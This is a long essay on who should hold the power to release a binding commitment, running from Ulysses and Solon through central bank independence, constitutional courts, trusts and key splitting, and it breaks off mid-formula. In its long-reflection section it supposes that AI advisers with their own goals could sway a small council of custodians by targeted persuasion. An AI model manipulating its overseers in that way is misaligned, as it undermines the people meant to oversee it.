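# Designated Custodians of a Commitment and the Problem of Guarding the Guardians

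## What a custodian of a commitment is

A custodian of a commitment is a person or small body with the power to lift a commitment that binds somebody else. A constitutional court may hold this power over limits a state has placed on itself, trustees may hold it over the terms of a gift, and a friend may hold it by keeping someone's car keys. People who bind themselves appoint custodians because they expect their own judgement to go wrong later but still want a way out if circumstances change. The problem of trust remains, since whoever made the commitment now depends on the custodian's judgement instead of their own. A civilization might likewise bind itself to postpone irreversible choices while it thinks about them with the help of AI systems, and leave a few people to decide when it has thought enough.

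The standard illustration comes from Book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*. The goddess Circe warns Ulysses (Odysseus in Greek) that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. She tells him to plug his crew's ears with wax and, if he wants to listen himself, to have them tie him upright to the mast. Ulysses passes on her most important order, that the men tie him tighter if he begs them to let him go. The Sirens offer him knowledge of the war at Troy and of everything that happens on earth. He wants to get loose and signals with his eyebrows because, as the Dickinson College Commentaries point out, he has no free hand. Two of the crew, Perimedes and Eurylochus, get up and add more rope. Once the ship is out of earshot, the men take out the wax and untie him.

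Ulysses's crew hold release authority, the power to declare that a commitment no longer binds. In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) reports often asking graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Spinoza's answer was that the men carried out Ulysses's command by refusing his later order to release him, and that kings give a similar command when they tell judges to ignore any royal order that conflicts with established law. Elster (2000) quotes this passage at the head of a chapter on constitutions in a book also titled *Ulysses Unbound*.

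That settles whom to obey during the song but not how to tell when it is over. Neither Circe nor Ulysses tells the men when to untie him, and Homer does not explain how a crew with wax in their ears could know that the singing no longer reached the ship. They most likely judge by distance. The Sirens start singing when the ship comes within shouting range, so men who can see the island well astern can work out that the danger has passed. The wax also helped by keeping the men from hearing Ulysses's reasons, though they could still see him plead with his brows.

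Solon, who wrote new laws for Athens in the early sixth century BC, left the city to escape pressure to change them. According to Herodotus, in *Histories*, the Athenians had sworn to live for ten years under whatever laws Solon proposed, so only he could repeal them. He sailed away for ten years so that nobody could force him to do so, saying that he wanted to see the world. Historians disagree about whether the oath took that form. Plutarch, in *Life of Solon*, gives the laws a term of a hundred years and describes the pressure. Visitors came every day to praise the laws, complain about them, suggest additions and cuts, or ask what each item meant. Solon thought it impossible to satisfy them, saw that refusing would make him hated, and hoped that in ten years the Athenians would get used to the laws.

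During his ten years abroad, Solon was a custodian whom nobody in Athens could threaten or argue with, but nobody could tell him if a law was doing harm either. Ulysses's men stayed on the ship and could see what was happening, whereas Solon knew only how much time had passed.

### Two ways to get a release wrong

Self-binding means acting now to prevent oneself, or one's successors, from making a certain choice later. In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the opening chapter of the same book, Elster says people usually do this to protect themselves against passion, changes in their preferences, and plans that look best in advance but not when the time comes to act. They bind themselves by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, delaying it, or keeping themselves ignorant that it exists.

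Elster's earlier book, *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), set stricter conditions, which Rothwell reviews in *Ulysses Rebound* (2025), a dissertation on constitutional commitment. The person must decide something now in order to make a later decision more likely. If the act changes the options available later, it must remove at least one. It must set off some causal process in the outside world, since a private resolution is too weak. Binding oneself now must be easier than holding out later would have been, and it must be done by an act rather than an omission.

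Custodians are meant to meet the demand for an outside process, a demand to which the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected. He observed that a drinker who hands the car keys to a friend has not set up much of a mechanism, because the arrangement depends on the friend's judgement at midnight, which the drinker does not control. Rothwell replies that losing control is the whole point of handing over the keys. That seems right as a defence of the practice, but it doesn't refute Waldron's observation, and the commitment is still only as good as the friend's judgement.

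The friend can make two kinds of error. Handing back the keys to someone who is still drunk is a wrongful release, because it lifts a commitment that should have stayed in force. Keeping them from someone who is now sober is a wrongful retention, because the commitment continues to bind after it should have ended. In Waldron's harder case, a child falls ill at a party where every adult is drunk or has no licence. The drinker gave no instructions for this, and it is unclear which error the friend would be making. Rothwell thinks the two might renegotiate on the spot. That may be possible, but the drinker would be negotiating with the same judgement the arrangement was meant to guard against.

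A little arithmetic shows how the two errors trade off. Suppose a custodian thinks there is a probability $p$ that the commitment ought to end. Let $R$ be the loss from a wrongful release and $K$ the loss from a wrongful retention. Releasing carries an expected loss of $(1-p)R$ and refusing carries $pK$, so the custodian should release only when

$$p > \frac{R}{R+K}.$$

If a wrongful release and a wrongful refusal are equally bad, the custodian should be more than 50% sure before releasing. If a wrongful release is, for example, nine times as bad, the custodian should be more than 90% sure. The size of $K$ depends heavily on whether a refusal is final. If the custodians can look again next year, $K$ is only a year's loss and caution does little harm. If they cannot, $K$ includes everything that staying bound will ever cause the principal to lose. The principal is the party that bound itself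 and for whom the custodian acts.

Constitutions face the same trade-off. Rothwell quotes Elster's point that framers who try to keep a constitution from becoming a suicide pact may undermine its ability to prevent suicide.

### Where to put the key

One option is to give nobody the power to release the commitment. Plutarch, in *Life of Lycurgus*, tells how the Spartan lawgiver made kings, senators and citizens swear not to change his laws until he came back from Delphi. When the oracle approved the laws, Lycurgus sent its answer home and starved himself to death so that the oath would never lapse. Plutarch also passes on a story that friends scattered his ashes at sea, at his request, so that the Spartans could not bring his remains home and argue that he had returned. Plutarch says the laws then stood for five hundred years, under fourteen kings.

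Plutarch admires this, but the same oath would have preserved bad laws just as long. If no one can grant a release, no one can grant one wrongly, but there is also no remedy when a commitment is wrongly kept in force. Spinoza's example was Persia, whose kings could not repeal a law once it was in force. In the chapter of the Book of Daniel that Spinoza cites, King Darius wants to save Daniel from a decree that Darius himself signed, but has to send him to the lions.

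The bound party can also be the custodian of its own commitment. Ulysses's crew tried this later on the day they passed the Sirens, when they reached the island where the sun god Helios kept his cattle. Ulysses made them swear not to touch the animals, and they kept the oath while the food lasted. Then contrary winds held them there for a month. While Ulysses was away praying, Eurylochus, one of the two men who had tightened his ropes, made a reasonable case for breaking the oath. He told the others that hunger was the worst of deaths and that they could build Helios a temple afterwards to make up for killing the cattle. They killed them, Zeus wrecked the ship, and only Ulysses survived. Eurylochus had felt none of the temptation when he guarded Ulysses's commitment on the ship, but on the island he was starving while guarding his own.

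Elster argues that a society has nothing outside itself to which it could hand its will, except perhaps international lenders such as the International Monetary Fund, and even they can only make a breach more expensive. States therefore tend to keep the power to undo their commitments but make it hard to use, by requiring supermajorities and slow amendment procedures.

A third party, the custodian proper, can refuse a principal in the grip of temptation and still release them when the reason for the commitment has passed. This improves on Lycurgus's ashes and the crew's oath, but the principal is now also exposed to the custodian's interests and mistakes. The friend with the keys may be drunk too, or may misjudge what drunk looks like. A custodian can make either error even when the principal is behaving well.

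### Binding oneself and binding others

Ulysses chose to be tied up, but Elster changed position on whether people who live under a constitution have likewise chosen their constraints. The 1979 book suggested that an electorate uses periodic elections to protect itself from its own impulsiveness. By 2000 Elster regarded this as a mistake, partly under the influence of the historian Jens Arup Seip, whom Elster quotes in the *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000): "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds that too stark but closer to the truth than the older view, and adds that Ulysses, besides having himself tied up, put wax in the ears of the rowers, who were given no choice.

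Elster argues that a person who makes a plan and is later tempted has one part that can plan for the whole and restrain the rest. He thinks a society has no such part, because no group within it has an inherent claim to speak for the general interest. Rothwell thinks Elster gave up too soon, because people can have commitments they never chose, such as a constitution.

Custodians need to know whether a commitment binds the people who made it or other people, because the answer determines what they should count as an error. Ulysses himself ordered his men beforehand to keep him bound and, in Spinoza's telling, thanked them afterwards. A court guarding a two-hundred-year-old clause has instructions from founders who are long dead, while the complaints come from people living under the clause now. If the founders used the clause to bind others, then holding to their intention could itself be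 wrongful retention.

### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed that humanity, once it is reasonably safe from catastrophe, should spend a long period working out its values before doing anything irreversible. They call this the long reflection. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord requires only enough confidence about the general direction, not a final answer, before each step that could fix a large part of the future. Ordinary life and minor decisions would carry on.

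Such a period would probably need commitments, including the obvious one not to lock in values. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) defines lock-in as the moment after which far fewer outcomes remain at all likely for some important feature of the long-run future. It mainly argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a given human, would make extreme lock-in technically feasible. Institutions could store detailed values without copying errors and pursue them for millions of years. Lycurgus had to rely on Spartans keeping an oath, but a commitment that used AGI in this way and that nobody could undo might be permanent.

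Another candidate commitment is a promise not to settle space yet. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that if separate groups send settlers in different directions, worldwide coordination could become permanently impossible. The reflection's later conclusions would then reach only some of humanity's descendants.

Ord would make commitments of this sort very hard to overturn but not impossible, on the model of a constitution. Somebody then has to judge when to overturn them, and here the comparison with Ulysses gives out. His crew could watch an island recede. The condition for ending a long reflection is that humanity has thought well enough about what matters, and no one can read that off from a distance. (Proposals for a "last judge", who would inspect the end product of moral reflection and could veto it, have to meet the same difficulty.)

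AI advisers, systems that supply arguments, forecasts or moral analysis to people who are deliberating, make a custodian's position more exposed. *AGI and Lock-in* observes that an institution can be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people, so anyone who wants to change it can concentrate on influencing them. An adviser with its own goals, or one whose developer would gain from an early release from the commitment, would only need to convince a majority of a small council rather than all of humanity. The council could hardly avoid AI advisers altogether, because much of the reflection it has to judge would consist of their work. It also lacks the kind of warning Circe gave Ulysses about the Sirens, and if it shut out all AI advice, it might lose some of the insights the reflection was meant to produce.

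### How custodians fail

The worry is much older than AI. In Juvenal's sixth satire, friends advise locking up a wife to keep her faithful, and the poet asks who will guard the guardians. In the translation printed in Cherwell's *Beyond Juvenal* (2018), he adds that the wife "plans ahead and begins with them." Plato had been confident that guardians would not need a guard, and in the *Republic*, during a discussion of drunkenness, Glaucon calls the idea absurd. Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, compares the two views and takes a position between them, partly because some people uphold rules out of conviction.

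Custodians fail in three main ways. Capture occurs when an interested party controls custodians through appointment, removal, reward or threat. A captured custodian may lift the commitment despite knowing that it should stand. Drift is a gradual, unintended change in what custodians value or in what they take the commitment to mean. Targeted persuasion is argument or presentation tailored to particular custodians to win their consent, and a custodian who gives way to it believes the release is right. The three can combine. For example, a party that controls appointments doesn't need to bribe anyone if it can find candidates whose views have already drifted its way, or whom it expects to be easy to persuade.

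## Why handing the decision to someone else can make a promise credible

Ulysses needed his crew because the song was going to change what he wanted. Economists have found a reason to appoint a custodian, despite the many ways custodians can fail, that applies even to a government that expects to keep its judgement and stay well informed. Other people base their decisions on what they expect the government to do later, and they won't believe a promise that it will have good reason to break.

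Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain where the best outcome is that nobody builds houses. Once the houses exist, the best course is to pay for dams and levees to protect them. The government can announce that it will never build the dams, but people who know that it does whatever is best at the time will build their houses anyway, and the army engineers will then build the dams. Economists call this problem, in which the plan that is best in advance stops being best once other people have acted, time inconsistency. Policymakers go wrong because nothing makes them count the effect that their predictable choices have already had on everyone else. Kydland and Prescott stress that they need not be "stupid or evil", or even short-sighted, for this to happen.

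### The inflation trap

Kydland and Prescott's main example was monetary policy. Workers and firms agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices rise faster than expected, labour is cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people. A government may want more employment than the economy normally delivers, perhaps because income tax discourages work, so it has a reason to create a little unexpected inflation.

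Later economists put the problem in a compact form. Let $\pi$ be inflation, $\pi^e$ the inflation the public expected, and $\varepsilon$ a random shock to output that averages zero and has standard deviation $\sigma$. Output differs from its normal level by $\pi-\pi^e+\varepsilon$, and the government would like it to be $k$ above normal. Its loss is

$$L=\pi^2+\lambda(\pi-\pi^e+\varepsilon-k)^2,$$

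where $\lambda$ is the weight it puts on output relative to stable prices. By the time it acts, wages are fixed, so it treats $\pi^e$ as given. It has also seen the shock. Setting the derivative of $L$ with respect to $\pi$ to zero gives its best choice:

$$\pi=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,(\pi^e+k-\varepsilon).$$

The public can do the same calculation. Its expectation has to match what the government will do on average, which is true only if $\pi^e=\lambda k$. Putting that back into the equation gives

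$$\pi=\lambda k-\frac{\lambda\varepsilon}{1+\lambda}.$$

Inflation therefore averages $\lambda k$. Output differs from normal by $\varepsilon/(1+\lambda)$, which averages zero, so the government gets nothing for the inflation.

In a made-up example with $\lambda=k=1$ and no shocks, a government that promises zero inflation and keeps its word has a loss of 1, because it never gets the extra output it wants. If the public believes the promise and the government breaks it by creating inflation of one half, the loss falls to 0.5. But if the public anticipates this, it expects higher inflation, which raises the government's best choice of inflation too. Expected and actual inflation match only when both are 1, and the loss is then 2, twice what it would be if the government had to keep its promise.

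### How attached the custodian should be

Kydland and Prescott wanted to take the choice away, and suggested that Congress might legislate simple monetary and fiscal rules that took effect only after a two-year delay. Such rules do not need a custodian. Debelle and Fischer (1994) observe in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* that a technical institute could carry them out. Their weakness, like that of Lycurgus's oath, is that the people who write a rule cannot foresee everything it will have to deal with. Rogoff (2021) recalls in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence* that the economist Milton Friedman wanted to write a fixed growth rate for the money supply into the US constitution. Friedman did not foresee the changes in payment systems that later made the demand for money very unstable.

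The alternative is to appoint somebody with discretion and the right biases. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain from a central banker who cares more about inflation, relative to employment, than society does. In the notation above, this custodian has a weight $\lambda'$ smaller than $\lambda$. The public knows who is in charge, so average inflation falls to $\lambda' k$. The price is that the custodian also does less to cushion output against shocks. Measured by the principal's own weight $\lambda$, the expected loss is

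$$\lambda'^2k^2+\frac{(\lambda'^2+\lambda)\,\sigma^2}{(1+\lambda')^2}+\lambda k^2.$$

The first term is the loss from average inflation and the second is the loss from shocks. The last is the loss from never getting the extra output, which no custodian can prevent. The table shows the results for $\lambda=k=1$, again with invented numbers.

| Custodian's weight on output, $\lambda'$ | Cost of average inflation | Cost of shocks, $\sigma=1$ | Expected loss, $\sigma=1$ | Expected loss, $\sigma=2$ |
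|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as the principal) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 4.00 |
| 1/3 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 1.74 | 3.61 |
| 0 (cares only about inflation) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 |

If a large shock is a good reason to relax the commitment, the custodian with $\lambda'=0$ never makes a wrongful release but commits wrongful retention whenever such a shock arrives. This is still better than having no custodian when shocks are moderate, but worse when they are twice as large. The best custodian is more attached to the commitment than the principal is, but not absolutely. The ideal $\lambda'$ is about 0.31 when $\sigma=1$ and about 0.53 when $\sigma=2$, so a principal that expects large shocks should pick a custodian closer to its own views. A principal with no temptation to break its word ($k=0$) should pick one who shares its views exactly.

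Such a custodian will attract complaints even when doing the job well. *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, a paper by Rogoff for the American Economic Association's 1986 meeting, describes a Congress that sincerely wants lower interest rates once wages are set and complains when the central banker refuses. Congress still reappoints the same person, because doing so keeps next year's inflation expectations down. A principal's complaints are therefore weak evidence that its custodian is doing the job badly.

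All this assumes that the public can tell what the custodian cares about. The economist Matthew Canzoneri objected that the public can never really know this. Rogoff replied that a rough idea is enough, and that people can form one from a candidate's career, friends and past statements. Governments may also choose badly. In a model by Dziuda and Pflueger (2025), a government facing re-election prefers central bankers who are tougher on inflation than is best for society.

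### An override that costs something to use

Even a well-chosen custodian will respond too rigidly to an extreme shock. In 1992, Susanne Lohmann proposed a solution, summarised by Debelle and Fischer, that lets the government overrule the central banker at a cost $c$. The government will do so only if its gain is larger than $c$. In the model above, its gain from replacing an inflation rate $\pi$ with the rate $\pi_g$ it would choose itself is $(1+\lambda)(\pi-\pi_g)^2$.

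Suppose $\lambda=k=c=1$ and $\lambda'=1/3$, and for simplicity hold expected inflation at 1/3, although it would be slightly higher in a full solution. A shock then cuts output by 2. Left alone, the custodian would set inflation at 0.83. The government would prefer 1.67 and would gain about 1.39 by imposing it, which is more than the cost of overruling, 1. Foreseeing this, the custodian raises inflation to 0.96, just enough that overruling is no longer worthwhile. The custodian much prefers this small concession to inflation of 1.67. If the shock had cut output by only 1, the government would have gained 0.68 by overruling, so the custodian could have ignored the threat.

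In the model, the government never uses its override because the custodian always gives way first. Real custodians sometimes misjudge how far they can go, so overrides should be rare but not unknown. Nobody can measure a custodian's independence by counting overrides, because the possibility of an override may have shaped every important decision even if none has ever happened.

### Whether the principal can simply take the power back

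If $c$ is very high, the custodian can behave exactly as Rogoff's does. If $c$ is zero, the custodian has to copy the government, so inflation again averages $\lambda k$ and the delegation achieves nothing.

Bennett McCallum's objection, in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), amounts to asking where $c$ is supposed to come from. A government that cannot commit itself to low inflation has the same difficulty committing itself to leave the central bank alone. In McCallum's view, contracts between the two do not remove the motive for breaking the promise and "merely relocate it". (This is close to the old question of who guards the guardians, except that here the danger comes from the principal.)

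Referees of Rogoff's 1985 paper had already raised this objection, calling an independent central bank a superficial veil that the government could strip away when it liked. Rogoff replied in the 1986 paper that a charter the legislature can revoke is still useful if revoking it takes time. Hearings and debates slow the process, and creditors have a strong incentive to delay it because they lose from surprise inflation. Rogoff conceded that the veil argument could not be dismissed lightly, and that if the whole legislature wanted to reverse the bank, nobody would be left to delay it. The 2021 chapter makes the case more confidently, stating that economists now take for granted that such frictions can amount to meaningful independence.

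Formal results mostly support McCallum on the case where taking the power back is free. Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, found that delegation then does not solve the credibility problem. Findings differ when taking it back is costly. Jensen found that a cost of replacing the central banker improves on poor outcomes but makes the best policy less credible. Driffill and Rotondi, in *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, found that with such costs more economies can sustain zero inflation than could without delegation. Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, look for the source of the cost in the political institutions of Western democracies, and offer the European Central Bank as an example of credible delegation.

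Even if McCallum is entirely right and nobody outside can enforce anything, some restraint can survive, because a breach changes what people expect next. *Inflation Targeting under Political Pressure* (Halac and Yared, 2020) models a central bank in this position, facing political pressure that only the bank can observe. The best arrangement it can sustain is a cap on inflation. If the bank breaks the cap, the public expects high inflation until the bank has gone through a spell of it. Fear of that spell keeps the cap in place most of the time, though inflation is still higher and more volatile than it would be with outside enforcement.

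Friction seems to me the stronger argument for central banks, because governments gain from inflation only when it is unexpected. If a legislature spends a year debating whether to take over the bank, wages adjust and there is nothing left to gain. Most commitments don't have this feature. If humanity had promised not to settle space yet, those who wanted to go would gain about as much after two years of hearings as before them. Delay would help only if the temptation passed or opponents used the time to organise. So Rogoff's reply works well for inflation but carries over only partly to custodians in general, who need to stay hard to remove for as long as the temptation lasts. Attempts to remove Federal Reserve governors test, among other things, how hard removal is in the United States.

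In *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy*, McCallum (2010) defends independent central banks by arguing that looser money raises output and employment within two or three months, while inflation follows after a year or two, so an impatient policymaker gives the early benefits too much weight. On this account, the custodian can share the principal's values and needs only a longer horizon and some protection from people with a shorter one. McCallum (1995) also denies that a central bank must give in to the temptation to inflate, since it could keep average inflation low and still respond to shocks. In the worked example with $\sigma=1$, a custodian who did this perfectly would reduce the loss to 1.50, lower than any value in the table. That custodian would have to keep to the policy out of conviction, because the temptation in the model would still be there every year.

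### The record on inflation

Early studies scored central banks in different countries on their legal independence and compared the scores with average inflation. Debelle and Fischer report that among industrialized countries, over ten-year periods, greater independence was associated with significantly lower inflation. They also summarise a well-known 1993 study by Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, which found lower and steadier inflation where central banks were more independent, but no difference in growth or in how much it varied.

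The apparent lack of any loss was odd, because Rogoff's custodian is supposed to sacrifice some output. Debelle and Fischer found signs of this loss in recessions. They measured the output lost, as a percentage of GDP, for each percentage point by which inflation fell. In the early 1980s it was 3.56 for Germany, whose Bundesbank was the model of an independent bank, and 1.83 for the United States. Across industrialized countries, recessions since the 1960s had reduced output more where the central bank was more independent. This may not mean that those banks were too strict, since the theory also allows that prices respond less to a slowdown when a bank is more credible, so the same fall in inflation requires a larger loss of output.

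The link between central bank independence and low inflation also has problems. Most of the indices rate a bank as more independent if its legal mandate gives more priority to protecting the currency, which makes the result almost true by definition. When Alex Cukierman added developing countries to the sample, the relationship between legal independence and inflation became positive, though not statistically significant. Countries that replaced their central bank governors more often did have higher inflation. That fits the idea that a custodian's independence depends on how hard it is to remove, although high inflation can also lead to a governor's dismissal.

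Reverse causation is the larger worry. A country whose voters hate inflation will probably keep it low and also give its central bank independence, so the bank's independence may be a result of the voters' views rather than the cause of low inflation. Debelle and Fischer take this seriously, and cite Peter Hall's argument that German wage bargaining deserves at least as much credit as the Bundesbank. Cukierman and colleagues tried to address the problem with instrumental variables and found that independence still went with faster growth, but this is little evidence about its effect on inflation.

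Later data have not settled the question. In *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, a speech marking twenty years of Bank of England independence, Debelle reports that Ed Balls and co-authors added two decades of data and still found lower inflation where central banks were free to choose their methods. But Debelle admits that crediting independence for this rests mostly on assertion, because inflation targets and cheap Chinese goods arrived at about the same time. Rogoff (2019) is more certain in *Is This the Beginning of the End of Central Bank Independence?* As recently as 1992, 45 countries had inflation above 40 percent, and Rogoff argues that the timing of its fall in different countries points to independence as the most important cause. *Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) finds that greater independence lowers inflation much more in the long run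 than in the short run. One would expect this if the public learns to trust a custodian only by watching it.

British inflation ran above target from mid-2010 to mid-2012, but Debelle notes that inflation expectations hardly moved, which would have been unlikely in earlier decades. The public apparently trusted that the Bank of England could let inflation run high for a while without giving up on the target.

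There is also some evidence of wrongful retention. In *The Economic Consequences of Banking Crises*, Hansen finds that these crises raise unemployment and shrink credit and stock markets more where central banks are more independent, and blames a narrow focus on inflation. Rogoff likewise says in a 2021 chapter that central banks made the recession after 2008 deeper and longer by suspending their usual rules too slowly. I think that independence probably did lower inflation, though nobody has established by how much, and that custodians who are too attached to their commitment do harm mainly in emergencies.

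### Agents and trustees

An "independent" decision-maker can be either an agent or a trustee, a distinction the political scientist Giandomenico Majone drew in 2001. A principal can instruct an agent, but chooses a trustee because it cannot instruct one. An agent saves the principal work, and the ideal agent wants what the principal wants. A trustee makes the principal's promise believable, and somewhat different preferences help it do so, as Rogoff's model shows. Close supervision improves an agent but can defeat the purpose of a trustee, because a trustee who obeys the principal's latest wishes makes the promise no more believable than if the principal had kept the decision.

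Central banks are usually independent in some decisions but not others. Debelle and Fischer distinguish goal independence, the freedom to choose what to aim at, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose how to achieve it. They want politicians to set the goal and the bank to choose the means and answer for the results. New Zealand did roughly this in a contract that set out the Reserve Bank's goals precisely and left the methods to the bank. *Institutions for Monetary Stability* proposes also giving the bank independence over goals, so that it could act quickly on advances in economics. Politicians would choose only a board of trustees to stand between them and the bank.

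Debelle and Fischer's division works because anyone can compare an inflation target with the published price index. It is much harder to apply to a council that has to decide when humanity has reflected for long enough. The principal could write "long enough" into the instructions, but the custodians would have to decide what it meant, and that would be setting part of the goal.

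## How the power to release is built: membership, votes and delays

When nobody can spell out in advance what would justify a release, whoever sets up the commitment has to rely on rules about who the custodians are and how they decide. These rules must cover who picks the custodians, how long they serve, who can ask for a release, how many votes it takes and how long everyone has to wait. Courts, trusts and cryptographers have set these rules differently, largely because they guard against different errors.

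### Clauses that nobody may amend

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, lets parliament change most articles by a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Article 79(3) rules out any amendment that affects the principles of human dignity, democracy or the rule of law, or the basic federal structure. Formally, nobody can lift this commitment, as with Lycurgus's oath, but the Federal Constitutional Court decides what the clause covers and can narrow it. In 1970 the court reviewed an amendment that allowed secret wiretaps and let a body chosen by parliament, instead of the courts, check them. Five of the eight judges read the clause narrowly and upheld the amendment, while the other three thought it violated the clause.

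The court can refuse an amendment but cannot propose one, and it acts only when somebody brings a case. Eight judges sit on each of its two panels, and a tie leaves the amendment in force, so an amendment survives with four votes. Suppose, for illustration, that each judge errs independently with probability 0.2. The panel would then let through 5.6% of the amendments it should block, and block 1.0% of those it should let through. That is a lenient rule for principles meant to last for ever. It makes more sense given that a bad amendment must first win two-thirds of both chambers. (Germans can also replace the whole constitution. Under Article 146, the Basic Law lapses when the people freely adopt a new one.)

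India's constitution has no unamendable clause. In *Kesavananda Bharati v State of Kerala*, decided on 24 April 1973, the Supreme Court held by seven judges to six that Parliament could amend any article but could not destroy the constitution's "basic structure". The judges did not give a complete list of what that structure contains, and later benches have added to it. In effect the court created a commitment and made itself the custodian, so a large enough bench could lift the commitment. In November 1975 the Chief Justice convened thirteen judges to reconsider the ruling, then dissolved the bench after two days. The Ninth Schedule is a list of laws that was supposed to be safe from challenge, but in 2007 nine judges under Chief Justice Sabharwal applied the doctrine to laws that Parliament had added to it since the 1973 ruling.

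German judges accused of inventing limits can at least point to a text. Indian judges can respond to threats the founders never imagined, but their critics have much less to hold them to.

### Choosing, keeping and removing the members

Germany's two chambers, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, each elect half of the sixteen constitutional judges. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Tasks & organisation* explains that electing a judge takes a two-thirds majority in either chamber, to keep the panels balanced, and that judges serve for twelve years or until they turn 68. They cannot be re-elected, which removes one reason to please the people who elected them. Under the German Law Archive's *Federal Constitutional Court Act*, they also cannot sit in parliament or government, or hold any other job except teaching law at a German university. Removing a judge requires a serious ground, such as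 a gross breach of duty, and the votes of two-thirds of the court. In India, Parliament can remove a judge for proved misbehaviour or incapacity, but since the 1990s senior judges have largely controlled who joins them. Members of some private bodies, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, also choose their successors.

The length of terms matters more when a release takes more votes. On a nine-member council with evenly staggered twelve-year terms, a seat falls vacant every sixteen months. Someone who controls every new appointment would need nearly seven years to choose five members and more than nine years to choose seven. Six-year terms would halve both periods.

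A two-thirds rule stops one party from filling the court alone, but it lets any group with more than a third of the votes block every candidate. Under a German reform of December 2024, another body may fill a seat if one chamber fails to do so in time. The German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *It must not be possible for the rule of law* (2024) explains that the reform also fixed the number of judges and their terms in the Basic Law. Previously, a bare majority could have changed them by ordinary law. Hamenstädt's *Strengthening the Resilience of the German Federal Constitutional Court* notes that the Bundestag approved the change by a vast majority only three days after it had voted no confidence in Chancellor Olaf Scholz. But the two-thirds rule for electing judges stayed in ordinary law, so a bare majority could still lower it. ConstitutionNet's *Resilience lite* (2024) had already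 called the plan half-hearted for leaving weaknesses that a hostile majority could use.

### Who may end a trust

In a trust, one person gives trustees property to manage for someone else, the beneficiary. Courts have disagreed about whether the beneficiary can end the trust. In *Saunders v Vautier*, an English case of 1841, a will required trustees to hold East India Company stock and save the dividends until Vautier turned 25. Vautier asked for everything at 21 and won, because nobody else had any claim to it. The rule now also covers trusts with several beneficiaries, provided all are adults of sound mind and all agree.

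*Claflin v Claflin*, decided in Massachusetts in 1889, reached the opposite result. A father's will gave his son $10,000 at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the rest at 30. The son sued to get the rest early. The court refused because the father had wanted the delay and nothing about it was illegal or against public policy. American courts have generally followed *Claflin* and will not end a trust early if that would defeat one of the founder's important purposes.

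The two courts in effect disagreed about who the principal was. The English court sided with the person living under the restriction, and the American court with the person who had imposed it. Elster's point that founders mostly bind other people supports the English answer, but that answer is hard to apply when some beneficiaries are children or not yet born, because they cannot consent. Since 1958 English courts have been able to consent for them. Most of the people who would benefit from a long reflection have not been born, so even under the English rule the living could not end it unless someone consented for future people, and whoever did so would be a custodian.

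Charitable trusts can last for ever, so courts also have a power called cy-près (from the French for "as near as possible"). If a trust's original purpose becomes impossible or impractical, a court can redirect the money to a similar one. Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist, left money to build public feeling against slavery, but the United States abolished slavery while his will was still in court. In *Jackson v Phillips* (1867), the Massachusetts court redirected the money to educating freed slaves. A custodian with this kind of power can alter a commitment that has become pointless instead of enforcing it or dropping it. Judges have kept the power narrow. In 1986 a California court refused to let a charitable fund for wealthy Marin County spend money elsewhere, although the fund had grown enormously and could probably have done more good in poorer places.

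### Splitting a key

Courts and trustees rely on other people to obey them, but cryptographers can make a release impossible unless enough custodians take part. In 1979 Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret into shares so that a chosen number of them recovers it and any smaller number reveals nothing. For example, any two of three people can recover the number 5 if each holds a different point on a line that crosses the vertical axis at 5. On the line $y=5+3x$, these points could be (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14). Two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Requiring three people takes a parabola, and each further person required raises the degree of the curve by one. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, so that a single share does not narrow down the possibilities.

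The best-known working example is the internet's root key, which computers use to check that answers from the Domain Name System, the internet's address book, are genuine. IANA runs the top of that system, and its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to switch on the device holding the key. Seven other people hold shares of a second key that protects the backups, and rebuilding it takes five of them. Using the root key is routine, and lookups start to fail if signing is late. Rebuilding from backups should almost never happen, so it makes sense to require more people.

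These people must not have ties to the operator, its parent organisation ICANN, or Verisign, which publishes the root data. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists fourteen officers from thirteen countries, seven for each of two sites. They have no fixed terms, and one has served since 2010. Every smartcard has the same PIN, published in the public policy, so security depends on people bringing their keys in person. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one officer describes checking seals and serial numbers and watching every step.

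But the officers cannot really stop the operator. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) lets staff drill open the officers' safe deposit boxes, while filming themselves, if the officers are unavailable and signatures are about to expire. The officers mainly make it hard for anyone to use the key without witnesses. This design is probably right for a system that has to keep running, but it would be a strange choice for a commitment meant to constrain the people who run it.

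The International Association for Cryptologic Research made the opposite mistake in its 2025 election. It had split the key to the results among three trustees and required all three shares, so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee lost a share, and Schneier (2025) reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that nobody could ever read the results. The association reran the election with a two-of-three rule, which heise online's *WTF* describes as slightly weaker security. If each trustee had, say, a 5% chance of losing their share, the old rule would fail 14% of the time and the new one 0.7%.

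### Counting the votes

Shamir's scheme works with any threshold, so designers still have to choose one. Suppose that each of nine custodians errs with probability 0.2, independently of the others. If the commitment should stand, the chance that at least $m$ of them wrongly vote to lift it is

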